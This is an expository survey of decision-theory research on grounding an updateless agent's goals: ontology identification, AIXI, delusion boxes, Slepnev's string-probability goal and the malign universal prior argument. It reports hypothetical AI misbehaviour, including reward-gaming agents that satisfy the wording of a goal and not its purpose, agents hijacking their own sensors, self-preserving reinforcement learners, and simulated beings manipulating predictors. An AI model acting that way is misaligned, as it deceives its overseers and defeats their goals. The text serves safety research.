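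In a 2014 discussion of this idea, Slepnev argued that an updateless agent finds itself by proof, without a separate link of this kind. He added that the goal has roughly the opposite difficulty, because people know paperclips only through experience. The link that UDT leaves out of the agent's beliefs therefore has to go into its goal. For example, if Cai were updateless and liked whatever looks cyan, its goal would have to be about tiles. Its builders would have to decide whether northern grey tiles count, and what to do if the world has no tiles.

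A mistake in the link is also harder to correct there. Cai can give up a wrong hypothesis when its predictions fail. A wrong utility definition produces no failed predictions. (Another participant suggested letting the goal refer to perceptions after all, which raises problems of its own.)

A third participant proposed an interpretation function, F(model, phrase), that returns whatever the phrase refers to in the model. For example, F(model, "me") is a configuration of billiard balls in a Newtonian model and a region of the universal wave function in a quantum mechanical one. The builders would write their preferences once, in ordinary terms such as "vanilla is better than chocolate", and F would translate them for each model. They could wait to work out F for a model until they encountered that model, which the participant thought was closer to how people handle their own vague concepts.

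Slepnev answered that the big problem is defining F. Given F, the builders have their rule, which is to count the things in F(model, "paperclip"). But to define F for "paperclip", they need a way to find the paperclips in every model, which is the problem they started with. F does separate stating what people want from finding it in a model, so the same F could work for paperclips, chocolate and people. An updateless agent can postpone some of the calculation but not the choice of rule, because its goal has to be complete from the start.

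Not every function of this form is suitable. Bensinger warned that if the links between experience and physics can be arbitrarily complicated, someone can claim that the universe is a single apricot whose atoms are each linked separately to some complex experience. An F with enough special clauses could likewise identify a paperclip in almost any history. Requiring very simple links doesn't solve this, because it favours worlds whose objects are shaped just like the agent's own mental states. The proposal includes no standard for telling a correct F from an incorrect one. Slepnev suggested that a scheme by Paul Christiano, which defines the goal through a person's long reflection, could be seen as a way of asking the agent to work out F.

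### Diamonds

Soares (2015), at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), reached the same problem in *Formalizing Two Problems of Realistic World-Models* while looking for a way to score an agent by what it achieves in its environment. The standard theory he started from treats the environment as a Turing machine, a simple abstract model of a computer. Human goals are about money or flourishing people, and it is unclear how to measure either in the record of such a machine.

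Soares replaced flourishing with diamond to avoid disputes about what flourishing is. The score is the number of carbon atoms covalently bonded to four other carbon atoms, added up over time. Even for this goal, one has to find the atoms in the machine. Soares and Fallenstein (2014) named the general problem ontology identification in *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*. The problem is how to identify the ontology of a given goal within a given model of the world, and for which types of model this is possible.

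In Arbital's example, the builders settle the ontology in advance by having the agent consider only universes of classical atoms. Each carbon atom is written as the number 6 followed by a list of the atoms bonded to it, so the agent measures diamond by counting the 6s whose lists contain exactly four 6s. To make the task as easy as possible, Arbital assumes the agent has unlimited computing power, no rivals and a ready-made link from each simulated universe to the agent's camera.

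This agent now runs in our universe and sees the results of quantum experiments. A universe of classical atoms doesn't produce such results by itself. The simplest remaining hypothesis is that a gigantic computer in a classical universe simulates quantum physics and controls what the camera shows. The agent therefore tries to increase the amount of diamond outside the simulation. It is not obvious what it would do in our universe, but it has no reason to make our kind of diamond.

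*The Value Learning Problem* (Soares, 2015) describes a similar failure in an agent that does learn the new physics. The agent moves from an atomic to a nuclear model, finds no basic carbon atoms there, and becomes indifferent between all the outcomes the new model allows. The small remaining probability that basic carbon atoms exist somewhere then determines what it does. An updateless agent with the same goal would act in much the same way without changing any probabilities. It needs a response to the input "results of quantum experiments", and this response can change the score only in the classical worlds on its list that somehow produce that input.

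One could instead allow every program as a hypothesis, but then the diamonds are much harder to find. In an example from Arbital, a program predicts the camera's images well because it simulates a whole universe, in which a superintelligent civilisation evolves and makes the predictions. A rule for extracting the amount of real diamond from this program would have to find that civilisation, decode its thoughts and look for a concept resembling diamond.

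Most of this work concerns agents whose models change as they learn. LessWrong's tutorial *ontology identification* defines the problem in terms of such changes. An updateless agent faces the problem before it has learned anything, because its goal has to cover every world-program it cares about.

A commenter on Arbital's article objected that the difficulty comes from using diamond as the example. Diamond is so easy to describe that people are tempted to write the goal directly in terms of one model of the world, which nobody expects to work for real human goals. A system that had learned from its perceptions what a programmer is could presumably use the same method to recognise programmers under a new physical theory. The commenter still accepted that getting agents to care about things in the world is a real problem.

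People's own behaviour gives the objection some support. *Embedded Agency* points out that everything people value seems to exist only in high-level models, such as those containing tables and chairs, and so their values survive even radical changes in physics. But an updateless agent needs its goal written as an expression, and people can't write down the ability that lets them carry their values across such changes. A commenter on *Towards a New Decision Theory* had already made a similar point about preferences in general, saying that people can use their preferences even though the full set is too large for them to state.

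### Four tests for a solution

A solution has to work even if we don't know the true laws of physics. Soares notes that reality looked Newtonian to scientists of past centuries, and that today's theories may also prove mistaken or incomplete. Writing one expression for each theory that physicists now take seriously would fail if the true theory were not among them.

The definition must also count the right things as instances, and even experts can get this wrong. One wording of the diamond goal on Arbital's *Diamond maximizer* counts carbon atoms bonded to exactly three others, which describes graphite. The same wording accepts any nucleus with six protons as carbon, regardless of neutrons, so it includes carbon-14, which forms the same bonds as ordinary carbon but is heavier and radioactive. Arbital compares deciding whether to include carbon-14 to deciding how much to care about chimpanzees,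 whose brains have many, but not all, of the parts of human brains. More facts about neutrons or brains do not settle such cases, because the answers depend on what people value.

Readers of *implications of automated ontology identification*, an Alignment Forum post, discussed whether a method could learn the boundary from a limited set of examples. If the examples contain only answers to factual questions, but the method still sorts every new case as people would want, the information about what people want must have come from somewhere else. One reader first suggested that it came from assuming that a true boundary exists.

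Even a definition that is correct for every familiar object can fail the third test, which is that it must give the agent no reason to satisfy its wording instead of its purpose. The expression N fails this test badly, because an agent that maximises N would make solid blocks of iron instead of paperclips. A kilogram of iron is enough for about a thousand paperclips, but a one-kilogram block can contain more than 10^20 sets of atoms that N counts, since the paperclip shape fits in a new place each time it shifts by one atom.

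The builders could add a clause requiring empty space around the wire, but Soares doubts that such patches are enough. His example is an early proposal by Bill Hibbard to build machines that maximise signs of human happiness, as judged by a trained recogniser. The highest score would come from huge numbers of easily made mechanical figures that set off the recogniser. If the builders banned the figures, the machine would look for the next easiest way to raise the count, because the goal contains no information about the size or moral worth of what it counts. Something similar happened in real hardware when Bird and Layzell (2002) used a search algorithm to design an oscillating circuit. The algorithm turned the tracks on the circuit board into a radio that amplified signals from nearby computers.

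Finally, even an agent that knows exactly what U is may be unable to work out, or even estimate, how its decision affects U. Soares and Fallenstein describe a box containing a complicated machine that drops a ball from one of two chutes. A reasoner may know every part of the machine and still be unable to say where the ball will come out, because there are too many steps to follow. Similarly, a rule that correctly found the paperclips in every possible program could leave the agent with an exact definition of what it wants but no idea which action would produce more of it.

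## Could the goal be about what the agent perceives?

People know what paperclips look like, so the builders might write the goal in terms of the agent's perceptions and leave out physics. The computer scientist Marcus Hutter defined an agent with this kind of goal, called AIXI, which is a mathematical ideal that no computer can run. AIXI's only goal is to collect rewards, which are numbers it receives through an input channel along with everything else it observes.

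### A reward that needs no physics

At each step, AIXI outputs an action, and the environment returns an observation that includes a reward between 0 and 1. AIXI's hypotheses are programs that take its actions as input and print observations. As in the universal prior, a program of length L starts with weight 2^−L. AIXI drops a program as soon as it prints something that AIXI did not observe.

Ring and Orseau (2011), in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, write the choice of action as a recursion. Let h be the history of actions and observations so far, and r(h) the latest reward. Up to a fixed horizon,

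v(ha) = Σ P(o | ha) · v(hao), summed over all observations o,

v(h) = r(h) + the largest v(ha) over all actions a.

The value of an action is the average value of the histories it may lead to. The value of a history is the reward just received plus the value of the best next action. Suppose two programs remain, one of 3 bits and one of 5 bits. Their weights are 1/8 and 1/32, so AIXI gives them probabilities of 80% and 20%. If the shorter program gives a reward of 1 for pressing left and the longer one gives a reward of 1 for pressing right, then with one step to go, pressing left has a value of 0.8 and pressing right has a value of 0.2.

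This calculation never looks inside the programs. They all have to print observations in the same format, so AIXI finds the reward in the same place whether a program simulates classical atoms, a wave function or a grid of cells. AIXI avoids the grounding problem because its goal doesn't mention anything beyond the channel. The builders could replace the reward with some other function of actions and observations, such as a score for camera images that show paperclips, provided the score has an upper limit. (Under some assumptions, according to *Convergence of Expected Utility For Universal AI* (2009), an unbounded utility function over perceptions makes expected utility undefined.)

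The format works because AIXI is outside its environment. Wyeth (2025), in *Unbounded Embedded Agency*, compares it to someone playing a video game, who exchanges signals with the console but whose brain the game can't alter. None of AIXI's hypotheses could contain AIXI anyway, since they are all computable and it is not. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, set out to state such embeddedness failures precisely and prove that they occur.

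### "My perceptions" is a free variable

An updateless agent is part of its world-programs, and nothing in those programs marks a boundary between the agent and the rest. Its utility definition also can't contain free variables, and "my perceptions" is one, because the phrase refers to different things for copies of the agent in different rooms.

A participant in the 2014 discussion with Slepnev suggested a way around this. The builders would write a perception module that counts paperclips and define utility by its output, with huge penalties for any world where something has altered the module. This is more promising than defining paperclips directly, because the builders have the module's full text. The agent could look for the module in a world-program the same way it looks for itself.

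But a world-program may contain many instances of the module, some that see paperclips and some that don't, and the goal has to produce a single number. Slepnev replied that the proposal requires a mathematical model of how agents come to have their perceptions. The model has to specify which perceptions occur and how much each counts.

He mentioned UDASSA, short for "universal distribution" and "absolute self-selection assumption", as an example of such a model. UDASSA assigns a weight to each observer-moment, which is everything that one observer experiences at one time. If we write an observer-moment as a bitstring m, its weight is the probability of m under the universal prior, so every program that prints m adds to it.

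A program can print m by simulating a universe and then running a decoder, which finds the right place in that universe's history and reads off m. Moments therefore get more weight if they occur in simple universes, at places that are easy to specify. The builders could multiply each moment's weight by the number of paperclips visible in it, up to some limit, and define utility as the sum of these products. This expression has no free variables because it replaces "my perceptions" with "all perceptions of this kind, weighted by the universal prior".

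### The lottery and the copies

Slepnev said that any such model would have to handle the usual puzzles about observers, such as a perception module that is copied only if it wins a lottery. Suppose the chance of winning is 1 in 1,000, and a machine turns each winner into 1,000 identical copies. How much should the experience of winning count?

If the observers in each world split a fixed weight, the copies make no difference and winning has a weight of 0.001. If every copy counts in full, the winners have a total weight of 0.001 × 1,000 = 1, against 0.999 for the loser, so winning has 1/1.999 of the total weight, or about one half.

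The agent's behaviour depends on which method it uses. Suppose it can either see one paperclip for certain or take a lottery ticket, where a winner sees ten paperclips and a loser sees none. By the first method, the ticket is worth 0.001 × 10 = 0.01 paperclips, so the agent declines it. By the second, it is worth about 5, so the agent accepts. An agent that counts copies can even make good news more likely, by its own measure, if it arranges to copy itself whenever good news arrives.

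UDASSA doesn't settle the matter by itself. Each copy adds to the weight of the winning moment, because a program that locates any one of them prints the same string. The amount it adds depends on the length of the description the decoder needs to locate it. If each copy is as easy to locate as a single winner would have been, the 1,000 copies multiply the weight by 1,000. If telling them apart takes ten extra bits, each copy has only 1/1,024 of a single winner's weight, and together they have about the same weight as one winner.

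The agent also can't learn from experience which method is right. Winners see a win and losers see a loss under either method, so no observation is evidence for one method over the other, and the builders would have to choose.

### The search for a "UDT-AIXI"

Slepnev was still interested in an updateless agent whose utility function is about perceptions. Nesov called this hypothetical agent "UDT-AIXI".

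Such an agent would have to differ from AIXI, which updates on what it observes. Even a simplified version of AIXI would therefore refuse to pay in Counterfactual Mugging, as a reader argued in the comments under Dai's *Where do selfish values come from?* (2011). Copying is also a problem. In an earlier LessWrong discussion, a participant imagined a coin toss that leads to many identical AIXI agents on one side and a single agent on the other. The agents would count the world with many copies once for each copy and hardly consider what their action does in the other world.

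Slepnev reported that he and Nesov had looked for a good definition of UDT-AIXI without finding one. One obstacle, raised in the earlier discussion, was that the agent would probably be uncomputable, like AIXI, so it was unclear how it could find itself in a computable universe. Another participant answered that AIXI is better understood as a definition of the right action than as a machine. UDT-AIXI would likewise define what a given reinforcement learner (an agent that learns from rewards) ought to do. This answers the computability objection, but the definition would still need a rule for weighting perceptions.

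Later work has not filled the gap. One attempt gave the environment programs access to an oracle that reveals the agent's policy, but its author reported that several faults in the resulting algorithm blocked the proofs. Wyeth uses a related oracle for a version of AIXI that predicts its own actions as well as its perceptions. This lets the agent learn from its own behaviour, which should matter in games against copies of itself. But the agent conditions on its history, so it isn't updateless, and a note in Wyeth's post marks the main theorem as currently broken.

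### Kosoy's intelligence metrics

When Slepnev asked whether one could define an updateless agent with a goal about perceptions, Vanessa Kosoy answered that her model allowed it. She had been looking for a measure of intelligence. The standard one, by Shane Legg and Hutter, scores an agent by its expected reward across all computable environments, and AIXI gets the highest score. In *Intelligence Metrics and Decision Theories*, Kosoy objected that this measure treats the agent as unbreakable, since nothing in the environment can change it, and that it defines utility by actions and observations instead of properties of the universe.

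Her 2014 post *Intelligence Metrics with Naturalized Induction using UDT* puts the agent inside the universe. It represents the universe as a sequence of numbers, Y, and starts from an "innate model", N, a first guess at how the universe works that includes the agent. N might describe a computer with sensory registers that can take any value, for example. A hypothesis H is a program that generates Y, and its weight is

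2^−L(H) · (1 − e^(−t(H)/t)).

Here L(H) is the program's length in bits, t(H) is how many steps it obeys N for, and t sets how long N is expected to hold. If t is 1,000 steps, a program that obeys N for only ten steps keeps about 1% of its usual weight, while one that obeys it for 5,000 steps keeps over 99%.

The metric also needs a function Q, which reads the agent's code out of Y, and a utility function U, which gives each Y a number between 0 and 1. The intelligence of a piece of code Q0 is

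I(Q0) = E_H[ E_max( U(Y(H)) | Q(Y(H)) = Q0 ) ].

The outer average, E_H, runs over hypotheses with the weights above. The inner average is about mathematics, since each H already determines the agent's code, which makes "the agent's code is Q0" a mathematical statement that may be false. Kosoy handles this with a method first proposed by Benja Fallenstein, which is to toss a coin for the truth of every statement and discard any set of results that contains a contradiction with a short enough proof. For example, two statements A and U can be true or false in four combinations. If a short proof shows that A implies U, the combination "A true, U false" is discarded. U is then true in the only remaining combination where A is true, even though A has a probability of only one third.

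The subscript "max" means that this search for contradictions goes as deep as it can without refuting the statement that the code is Q0. In simple cases such as Newcomb's problem, the proofs that link a choice to its result are short compared with the proof of the choice itself, so the search can find the link before it reaches a refutation. This serves the same purpose as Nesov's diagonal rule.

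A goal about perceptions fits this scheme because N contains the sensory registers. U can be any function of their contents, and every Y is written in N's terms. If the real universe is quantum mechanical and N is classical, H has to include both the quantum laws and the rules that turn them into classical events. The agent can learn those rules, which it couldn't do if they were part of its goal.

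N also determines the answers to puzzles about copying. Kosoy expected the probabilities of an agent's future sensations to depend heavily on N and did not claim to have found a universal law for them. If N allows for the computer's destruction, any sensations after that are undefined.

Within weeks she had found several faults. There was no easy way to choose t. An agent that begins with confidence in N has in effect already updated, so it isn't fully updateless. It also has trouble with versions of Counterfactual Mugging in which it doesn't exist in the other universe, because N assumes that the agent exists. The agent can also lose all trust in its own reasoning. Suppose N describes the agent as a brain made of elementary particles, and the agent discovers that it is a computer simulation that models only molecules. N was wrong from the start, so the agent no longer has grounds for trusting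 its own mind.

Her revision uses two universes. In an ideal universe, X, the agent's hardware always obeys N. The physical universe, Y, comes from the ordinary universal prior and need not obey N at all. The new measure is

I(q) = E_T[ E_D[ E_L[ U(Y(D)) | Q(X(T)) = q ] ] | N ],

where T is a random program that generates X, D is a random program that generates Y, and E_L is an average over unproved mathematics. The condition N restricts only T. The agent's code, q, is in X, but U scores Y. Nothing physical connects the two universes. The choice of q matters in Y only because Y may contain imperfect versions of the agent whose code depends logically on the same process.

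Without the parameter t, there is no longer a convenient place to represent perceptions. U now has to score every possible Y, including those with no computer or sensory registers. Kosoy acknowledged that the problem of ontology had returned in a different form. She sketched a way to extend a goal from one simple model to all universes, and developed the idea further in 2015.

### Seizing the inputs

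Slepnev said that even with the right model of perceptions, he would not build an agent whose goal is about what it perceives, because it might hijack the inputs of its perception module instead of doing useful work. A penalty for altering the module doesn't prevent this, because the agent can put a photograph of paperclips in front of the camera without altering the module.

Ring and Orseau modelled the danger with a "delusion box", which sits between the environment and the agent's senses. With each action, the agent sends the box a program that can replace the observation with any other. A reinforcement learner can set the box to report a reward of 1 forever. Let p be the probability that such a box exists and r the average reward the agent expects without using it. The expected reward per step is at least p if the agent uses the box and at most p·r + (1 − p) if it doesn't. The agent will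 therefore use the box once p exceeds 1/(2 − r). If r is 0.5, the agent has to be more than two-thirds sure that the box exists, and it can become that sure by exploring.

Ring and Orseau argued that two other agents would also use the box. An agent whose goal is defined by its observations can generate the observations it wants, and an agent that tries to predict its inputs can make them trivially predictable. Only an agent that seeks knowledge would not use the box constantly, because the box hides the environment it wants to learn about. In a simplified case where the environment can also rewrite the agent's code, the best reinforcement learner acts like an agent whose only aim is to preserve its code. They presented most of these results as arguments rather than full proofs.

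Hibbard (2011), in *Model-based Utility Functions*, replied that a goal can depend on observations without being about them. He noted that he cares about his dogs when they are out of sight, by consulting a mental model of where they are. His agent first finds the program q that best explains its history h, allowing for the program's length. It then computes

u(h) = Σ P(z | h, q) · u_q(h, z),

summed over the possible histories z of the program's internal states. The score depends on what is probably happening inside the model.

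Hibbard tested the idea on a small world with three yes-or-no variables. The agent sees two of them and scores a point whenever it correctly states the third. The variables follow a regular pattern, except that one of them flips by chance in 1% of steps. The agent can also overwrite what it sees, but it doesn't, because it would then miss the chance flips and guess less accurately. Hibbard pointed out that this motive depends on the world being unpredictable. Once an agent has an accurate model of a deterministic world, it no longer has a reason to keep looking.

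Moving the goal into the model doesn't always help. *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* (2016) gives the example of a utility function that scores each state of the world by the reward the agent's sensor reports in that state. A state where the sensor is stuck at 1 gets the top score, so the agent still has an incentive to deceive itself. Hibbard responded privately that he had instead meant functions about things like people and their health.

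But a function about people needs a way to find them. In Hibbard's scheme, the builders supply descriptions, such as a name, an address and some photographs, and an algorithm matches these to structures in the learned model. He assumed that this algorithm exists and accepted that the agent may fail if nothing matches. His defence against delusion therefore still needs the interpretation function F from the 2014 discussion. Matching is easier for his agent than for an updateless one, because his agent needs a match only in the one model it has learned.

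### Selfish agents

A goal about one's own perceptions is also the simplest form of selfishness. In *Where do selfish values come from?*, Dai asked how selfish values could fit into decision theory. He knew of three designs for a selfish agent. It could have a utility function over perceptions, as AIXI does. It could be a UDT agent whose goal includes a detailed description of that agent from the start. Or it could begin by caring about everyone and, with each observation, stop caring about anyone who has not observed the same thing.

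An agent with AIXI's design or a shrinking circle of concern would refuse the Counterfactual Mugger, so it would want to change itself. Dai gave a simpler example in the comments. Someone is about to copy you and will then offer one copy a choice between 1 unit of pleasure for itself and 2 units for the other copy. If you expect to be either copy with equal probability, the first option is worth 0.5 to you now and the second is worth 1. You want the copy to choose the second option, but if it cares only about its own perceptions, it will choose the first.

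The design with a built-in description avoids this conflict, but Dai doubted that it fits humans, who are not born with detailed descriptions of themselves. He thought people might have started with one of the other designs and changed since. An AI whose concern shrinks with each observation would freeze its current values, but a person might decide the shrinking was a mistake and undo it. Anyone who undid all of it would no longer be selfish. Dai did not know which of these was right.

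One reader objected that people don't need a description of themselves to care about themselves, because they can point to themselves instead. A file offset stored on a computer works like this. The number picks out the right data on that computer but something else on another. People may well care about themselves this way, but an updateless agent can't, because a symbol whose meaning depends on its location is a free variable.

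## Could the goal be to make certain descriptions more probable?

Unlike "my perceptions", a string of bits is the same object wherever the agent is. Slepnev (2011), in *A way of specifying utility functions for UDT*, built a goal on this fact. The builders write down the shape of a paperclip as a bitstring and give the agent the goal of making that string as probable as possible under the universal prior. If s is the string, the utility definition is

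P(s) = Σ 2^−L(p), summed over all programs p that print s,

where L(p) is the length of p in bits. UDASSA uses the same sum to weight experiences, but here the sum itself is the goal. Once the builders have chosen a programming language, the expression has no free variables, and it doesn't mention physics. If a program can compute the real universe, that program is already somewhere in the prior, and the builders don't need to know which one it is.

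### How a decision changes the sum

Some programs simulate a universe that contains the agent and run a decoder on it, as in UDASSA. The length of such a program is fixed, so its weight is too. But its output depends on what the decoder finds, which may depend on the agent's decision.

In the toy language with four programs, the string 0000 had a probability of 1/8. Suppose the program 10, with a weight of 1/4, simulates a small world and prints whatever is on the wall of the agent's room. If the agent writes 0000 on the wall, the probability of 0000 rises to 1/8 + 1/4 = 3/8. By changing its world, the agent has moved a weight of 1/4 to 0000 from whatever the program would otherwise have printed. The agent can do this even though no algorithm can compute P exactly. Other programs print s without simulating anything, for example because they contain a copy of it. They add the same amount to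 P(s) whatever the agent does, so they don't affect its choice.

Slepnev suggested giving the agent a way to act, such as an Internet connection. He expected it to find our world among the programs, locate itself there, and reshape everything so that it "looks like a paperclip from as many points of view as possible". Each decoder in the sum is a point of view. The agent would be as willing as AIXI to kill everyone, but Slepnev thought it less likely to mine its own processor for silicon or lose interest in the outside world. Unlike AIXI, this agent can work out that its influence depends on a machine inside the universe.

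### A balance of paperclips and staples

Maximising P(s) is still ordinary expected utility maximisation. If each program p is weighted by 2^−L(p) and has a utility of 1 when it prints s and 0 when it doesn't, the expected utility is P(s). But a goal can also use the prior in ways that don't reduce to a weighted average. In Slepnev's example, string A describes a paperclip, string B describes a staple, and the agent has to minimise |P(A) − P(B)|.

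Suppose the programs that the agent can't influence give A a total of 0.003 and B a total of 0.001. The agent controls one more program, with a weight of 0.001, which can print either string. The totals will differ by 0.003 if it prints A and by 0.001 if it prints B, so the agent makes a staple. If the outside totals were swapped, it would make a paperclip, even though nothing in its own world had changed. A utility function for that world alone would have to give the paperclip and the staple fixed scores, so it couldn't produce both choices. Dai's agent that wants an apple in one world and an orange in another violates Independence in the same way.

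People living near the agent might see it produce only staples and conclude that it values staples. Slepnev described such an agent as choosing among several possible universal priors, whereas an ordinary agent takes one prior as given and averages over its universes. But the formula rewards only the balance between the two strings, so a prior in which both are extremely rare satisfies it as well as one in which both are common.

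### One good address or a billion poor ones

A program that reads s out of a universe has two parts. The universe's laws and starting state take U bits, and the decoder, including the address it reads from, takes D bits. The program's weight is 2^−(U + D). U is the same for everything in a given universe, so the agent can only reduce D there, by choosing where s appears and in what form.

If the decoders are otherwise the same, one copy of s that a decoder can find with a 20-bit address has as much weight as 2^30 (about a billion) copies with 50-bit addresses. An agent might therefore do better by placing one copy at an easily described spot than by filling a planet with copies.

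*The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* (Xu, 2020) discusses which places have short descriptions. (The Solomonoff prior is another name for the universal prior.) Xu's main example is the Game of Life, a cellular automaton in which each cell is alive or dead. A cell that was alive at the start is easier to specify than most others, and printing its state takes fewer instructions than printing the opposite. A program could also print whether the number of live cells is odd or even. In our universe, a program could print a 1 or a 0 every hour from the year 2100, depending on whether there is a cubic metre of iron on the Moon, but this would take a long description and so have little weight. Because weight falls so fast with description length, Xu thought that very small regions of space might be enough for most of the influence anyone could have.

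Locating s also requires specifying a time. The simplest time to specify is the beginning of the universe, when no agent exists yet to change anything. But some very late times are also easy to specify. A typical number with a thousand binary digits takes about a thousand bits to write down, while 2^1000 takes only a few dozen bits in a suitable language. The agent would therefore have reason to ensure that a copy of s is in an easily described place at a time step with such a short description.

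### The dispute over the decoder

A reader of Slepnev's post objected that a description of a memory chip's wave function looks nothing like the bits stored on it. Another answered that a relatively short program turns one into the other. Someone replied that they severely doubted this, because in many cases finding and interpreting the memory might take more data than specifying both the universe and the stored content.

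The test case in this exchange was a working computer built inside the Game of Life, available as a ready-made pattern with the program Golly. Anyone who believed in short decoders could run the pattern for a while and then try to extract the contents of its memory from the raw data with a hex editor, which displays the bytes of a file. The claim about a short program turned out to be about a universe containing only the memory and its data, a case dismissed as useless in the same thread.

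The Golly test measures how hard it is for a person to discover a decoder, whereas P(s) depends on how long the decoder is. The pattern's designer could state where the memory begins, how far apart its units are, and which arrangement of cells stands for a 1. That description might be fairly short even if a stranger would need months to find it. For an ordinary chip in our universe, the description would also have to pick out one planet, one machine and one moment, so the doubt is stronger in that case.

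But the agent can adapt the world to the decoder. In a rough estimate for the Game of Life, Xu allowed up to 6 bytes for the rules, 8 for a starting pattern from which intelligent life might develop, and 2 for a decoder that reads one cell at regular intervals. The total is about 16 bytes, though he considered anything from 10 to 1,000 reasonable. A two-byte decoder is too short to locate a memory chip, so it works only if the inhabitants bring the data to the cell it reads. An agent that wants s to be probable has a strong incentive to do that.

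Even if all the available decoders are long, the goal still affects what the agent does. Programs that simply contain s would then supply almost all of P(s), but the agent can't change those programs, so it would compare its options by the tiny remainder.

### Paperclips or records of the string?

A wire paperclip adds to P(s) only through a decoder that measures its shape and writes the result in exactly the format the builders used for s, with the same resolution and orientation. A program whose output differs from s by even one bit adds nothing. A row of marks that spells out s needs only a decoder that reads marks. If that decoder is 40 bits shorter, one row of marks adds about as much to P(s) as a trillion paperclips that are equally easy to locate.

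An agent with this goal would probably build large, conspicuous records of the string and few paperclips, if any. The builders could switch to a string that describes a paperclip atom by atom, but the agent could write that down too. The proposal doesn't require knowing the true physics, but it rewards the agent for producing descriptions of paperclips rather than paperclips.

Slepnev worried that well-meaning people might use his method for human happiness. They could work out which computational descriptions of the brain correspond to happiness and ask an AI to make those descriptions more probable. He thought a correct implementation could work and could be better than an AI with no concern for people, but that many human values would still be lost. He therefore asked anyone who invented a powerful mathematical intuition not to build "a paperclipper for human happiness".

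The preference for records is another problem with the plan. A file that describes a happy brain adds as much to the string's probability as a living brain with an equally short decoder, even though the file doesn't require anyone to be happy. The file is also probably easier to decode.

### Other minds in the prior

Slepnev's agent is a reasoner inside a simulated universe that deliberately changes the universal prior. Reasoners in other universes might do the same. Paul Christiano, whom Slepnev thanked for some of the ideas in his post, discussed interference by simulators in the same month. *Hazards for formal specifications* (Christiano, 2011) dealt with attempts to define human values and behaviour mathematically. In 2016, Christiano argued that the universal prior may be "malign" because beings in simulated universes would use it to manipulate anyone who relied on it for important predictions.

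In Xu's version of the argument, someone uses the prior to predict what a person will type next, keeping every program that has printed the correct text so far. One program simulates the person and the room. Another simulates the whole universe and picks out the keyboard. The second may be shorter, because the beginning of the universe is simpler to describe than the room and the prior doesn't penalise long running times. A third simulates a different, simpler universe, whose inhabitants simulate ours and copy the person's typing to a place that is easy to specify. This program predicts as well as the others until the inhabitants write something false at a moment that matters to them.

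Xu compares the detour through another universe to a version of Python in which programmers must type every letter ten times. The shortest way to write almost any program is to type only the command "exec" this way and pass it the rest as ordinary Python.

Xu argues that a program that predicts correctly and then lies need not be longer than one that just keeps predicting correctly. The program contains only the laws and starting state of a universe whose inhabitants later decide to lie, so the lie adds nothing to the program's length.

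The manipulators can also concentrate their efforts. Xu guesses that between one in a million and one in a billion universes use a version of the prior that favours the manipulators' own universe, and that one decision in a thousand is important enough to influence. By ignoring everything else, they gain a factor of 10^9 to 10^12, which is equivalent to shortening their program by 30 to 40 bits.

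Cohen and Hutter (2025), in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, reject this argument. Christiano had pointed out that an honest program has to specify where in the universe the data come from, which makes it long, so a rival program could be shorter. Cohen and Hutter reply that the manipulators have to pick out the same location when they choose what to copy, so the rival program doesn't avoid that added length. And if the manipulators choose at random from some range of important worlds, a program without manipulators could choose from that range directly, which should make it much simpler. They add that if this reply were wrong, we ought to believe that a demon is feeding us our own observations.

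Wyeth had also been sceptical, but he partly changed his mind. *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument* (Wyeth, 2025) explains that the universal prior doesn't assume its data come from a thinking being's surroundings. They could equally come from the inside of a star, so an honest program needs extra bits to single out a planet with life. Simulators would only be interested in decision makers, so a program that makes its predictions through them can leave out most of those bits.

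Dai described the case in terms of program lengths. Suppose two universes have the same laws, and a civilisation in one of them runs a trillion simulations of the other. The program for the original planet consists of the laws, the starting conditions and a pointer to the planet. The program for a simulation consists of the same laws, different starting conditions and a pointer to the simulation. If the two programs are about equally long, the simulations together have about a trillion times the weight of the original.

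Wyeth still guessed that the prior probably isn't malign in practice. The manipulators' universe would have to be simple and have enormous computing power, and intelligent life would have to evolve there early enough for its simulations to have short addresses. The inhabitants would also have to care a lot about other universes.

The blogger nostalgebraist (2024) raises a different difficulty in *am i confused about the malign universal prior argument*. Beings in a computable universe could influence the universal prior, but they can't compute it, so they can't simulate anyone who uses it and don't understand it well enough to steer it. They could study practical substitutes for the prior but couldn't influence them, because a practical method would favour fast programs, and a program that simulates a whole universe before it prints anything useful is slow. A commenter answered that approximate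 knowledge may be enough, just as one of ten experts advising a government can guess how to win its trust without building a copy of the government and the other nine experts.

These objections have less force against Slepnev's agent than against a manipulator. The agent doesn't have to match anyone's data, and it gains from every decoder that reads s in its world. To raise P(s), it needs to know only that one policy makes programs with more total weight print s than another policy does. (The balance between paperclips and staples is harder, because the agent has to know which of the two probabilities is larger.)

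A goal that people extract from the prior would be more exposed to manipulation. Xu mentions that Christiano suggested, as a desperate measure, using the prior to construct a utility function that will control the entire future. Such an important decision would attract manipulators, so the resulting function would probably represent the values of some simulated universe. Slepnev's builders type in the string themselves, so no manipulator can change the agent's goal.

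Other universes could still change the best way to raise P(s). Suppose the inhabitants of a universe whose program is 100 bits shorter than ours can predict the agent's policy. A copy of s there has about 10^30 times the weight of a copy here with an equally long decoder. If they will write s only if the agent arranges our world to suit them, accepting is the policy with the highest P(s). Nobody has shown that such inhabitants exist or would make this offer, and most of Wyeth's conditions would apply to them too. But if they did make it, the agent would have no reason to refuse, since a copy of s in their universe serves its goal as well as a copy in ours.

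## Could the goal be defined in a simple model and searched for in every universe?

Slepnev's agent gains only from programs that print one exact string, so records of the string serve it better than paperclips do. In *Anatomy of Multiversal Utility Functions* (2015), Kosoy, then posting as Squark, worked out a goal with more structure. The agent's builders pick a small model world that they understand completely and write a utility function for it. They then extend the function to all possible universes, so that the agent looks for places where the model world's rules hold and pursues the goal there.

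*Parallel Universes* (Tegmark, 2003) describes a four-level hierarchy of universes. Kosoy began with the top level, Level IV, which contains every mathematical structure. Nobody knows how to define that collection, so she replaced it with the set of all infinite binary sequences. Each sequence x stands for the whole history of a universe, written in bits. She argued that nothing larger is needed, because an agent perceives only finitely many bits in any finite time.

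The sequences get their weights from the Solomonoff measure, μ, which is the universal prior adapted to endless outputs. Feed a computer random bits, as before, but let it go on printing forever. The measure of a set of sequences is the probability that the printout belongs to the set. The agent's goal is the average utility of the printout:

E(U) = ∫ U(x) dμ(x).

A UDT agent picks the policy that makes this average largest.

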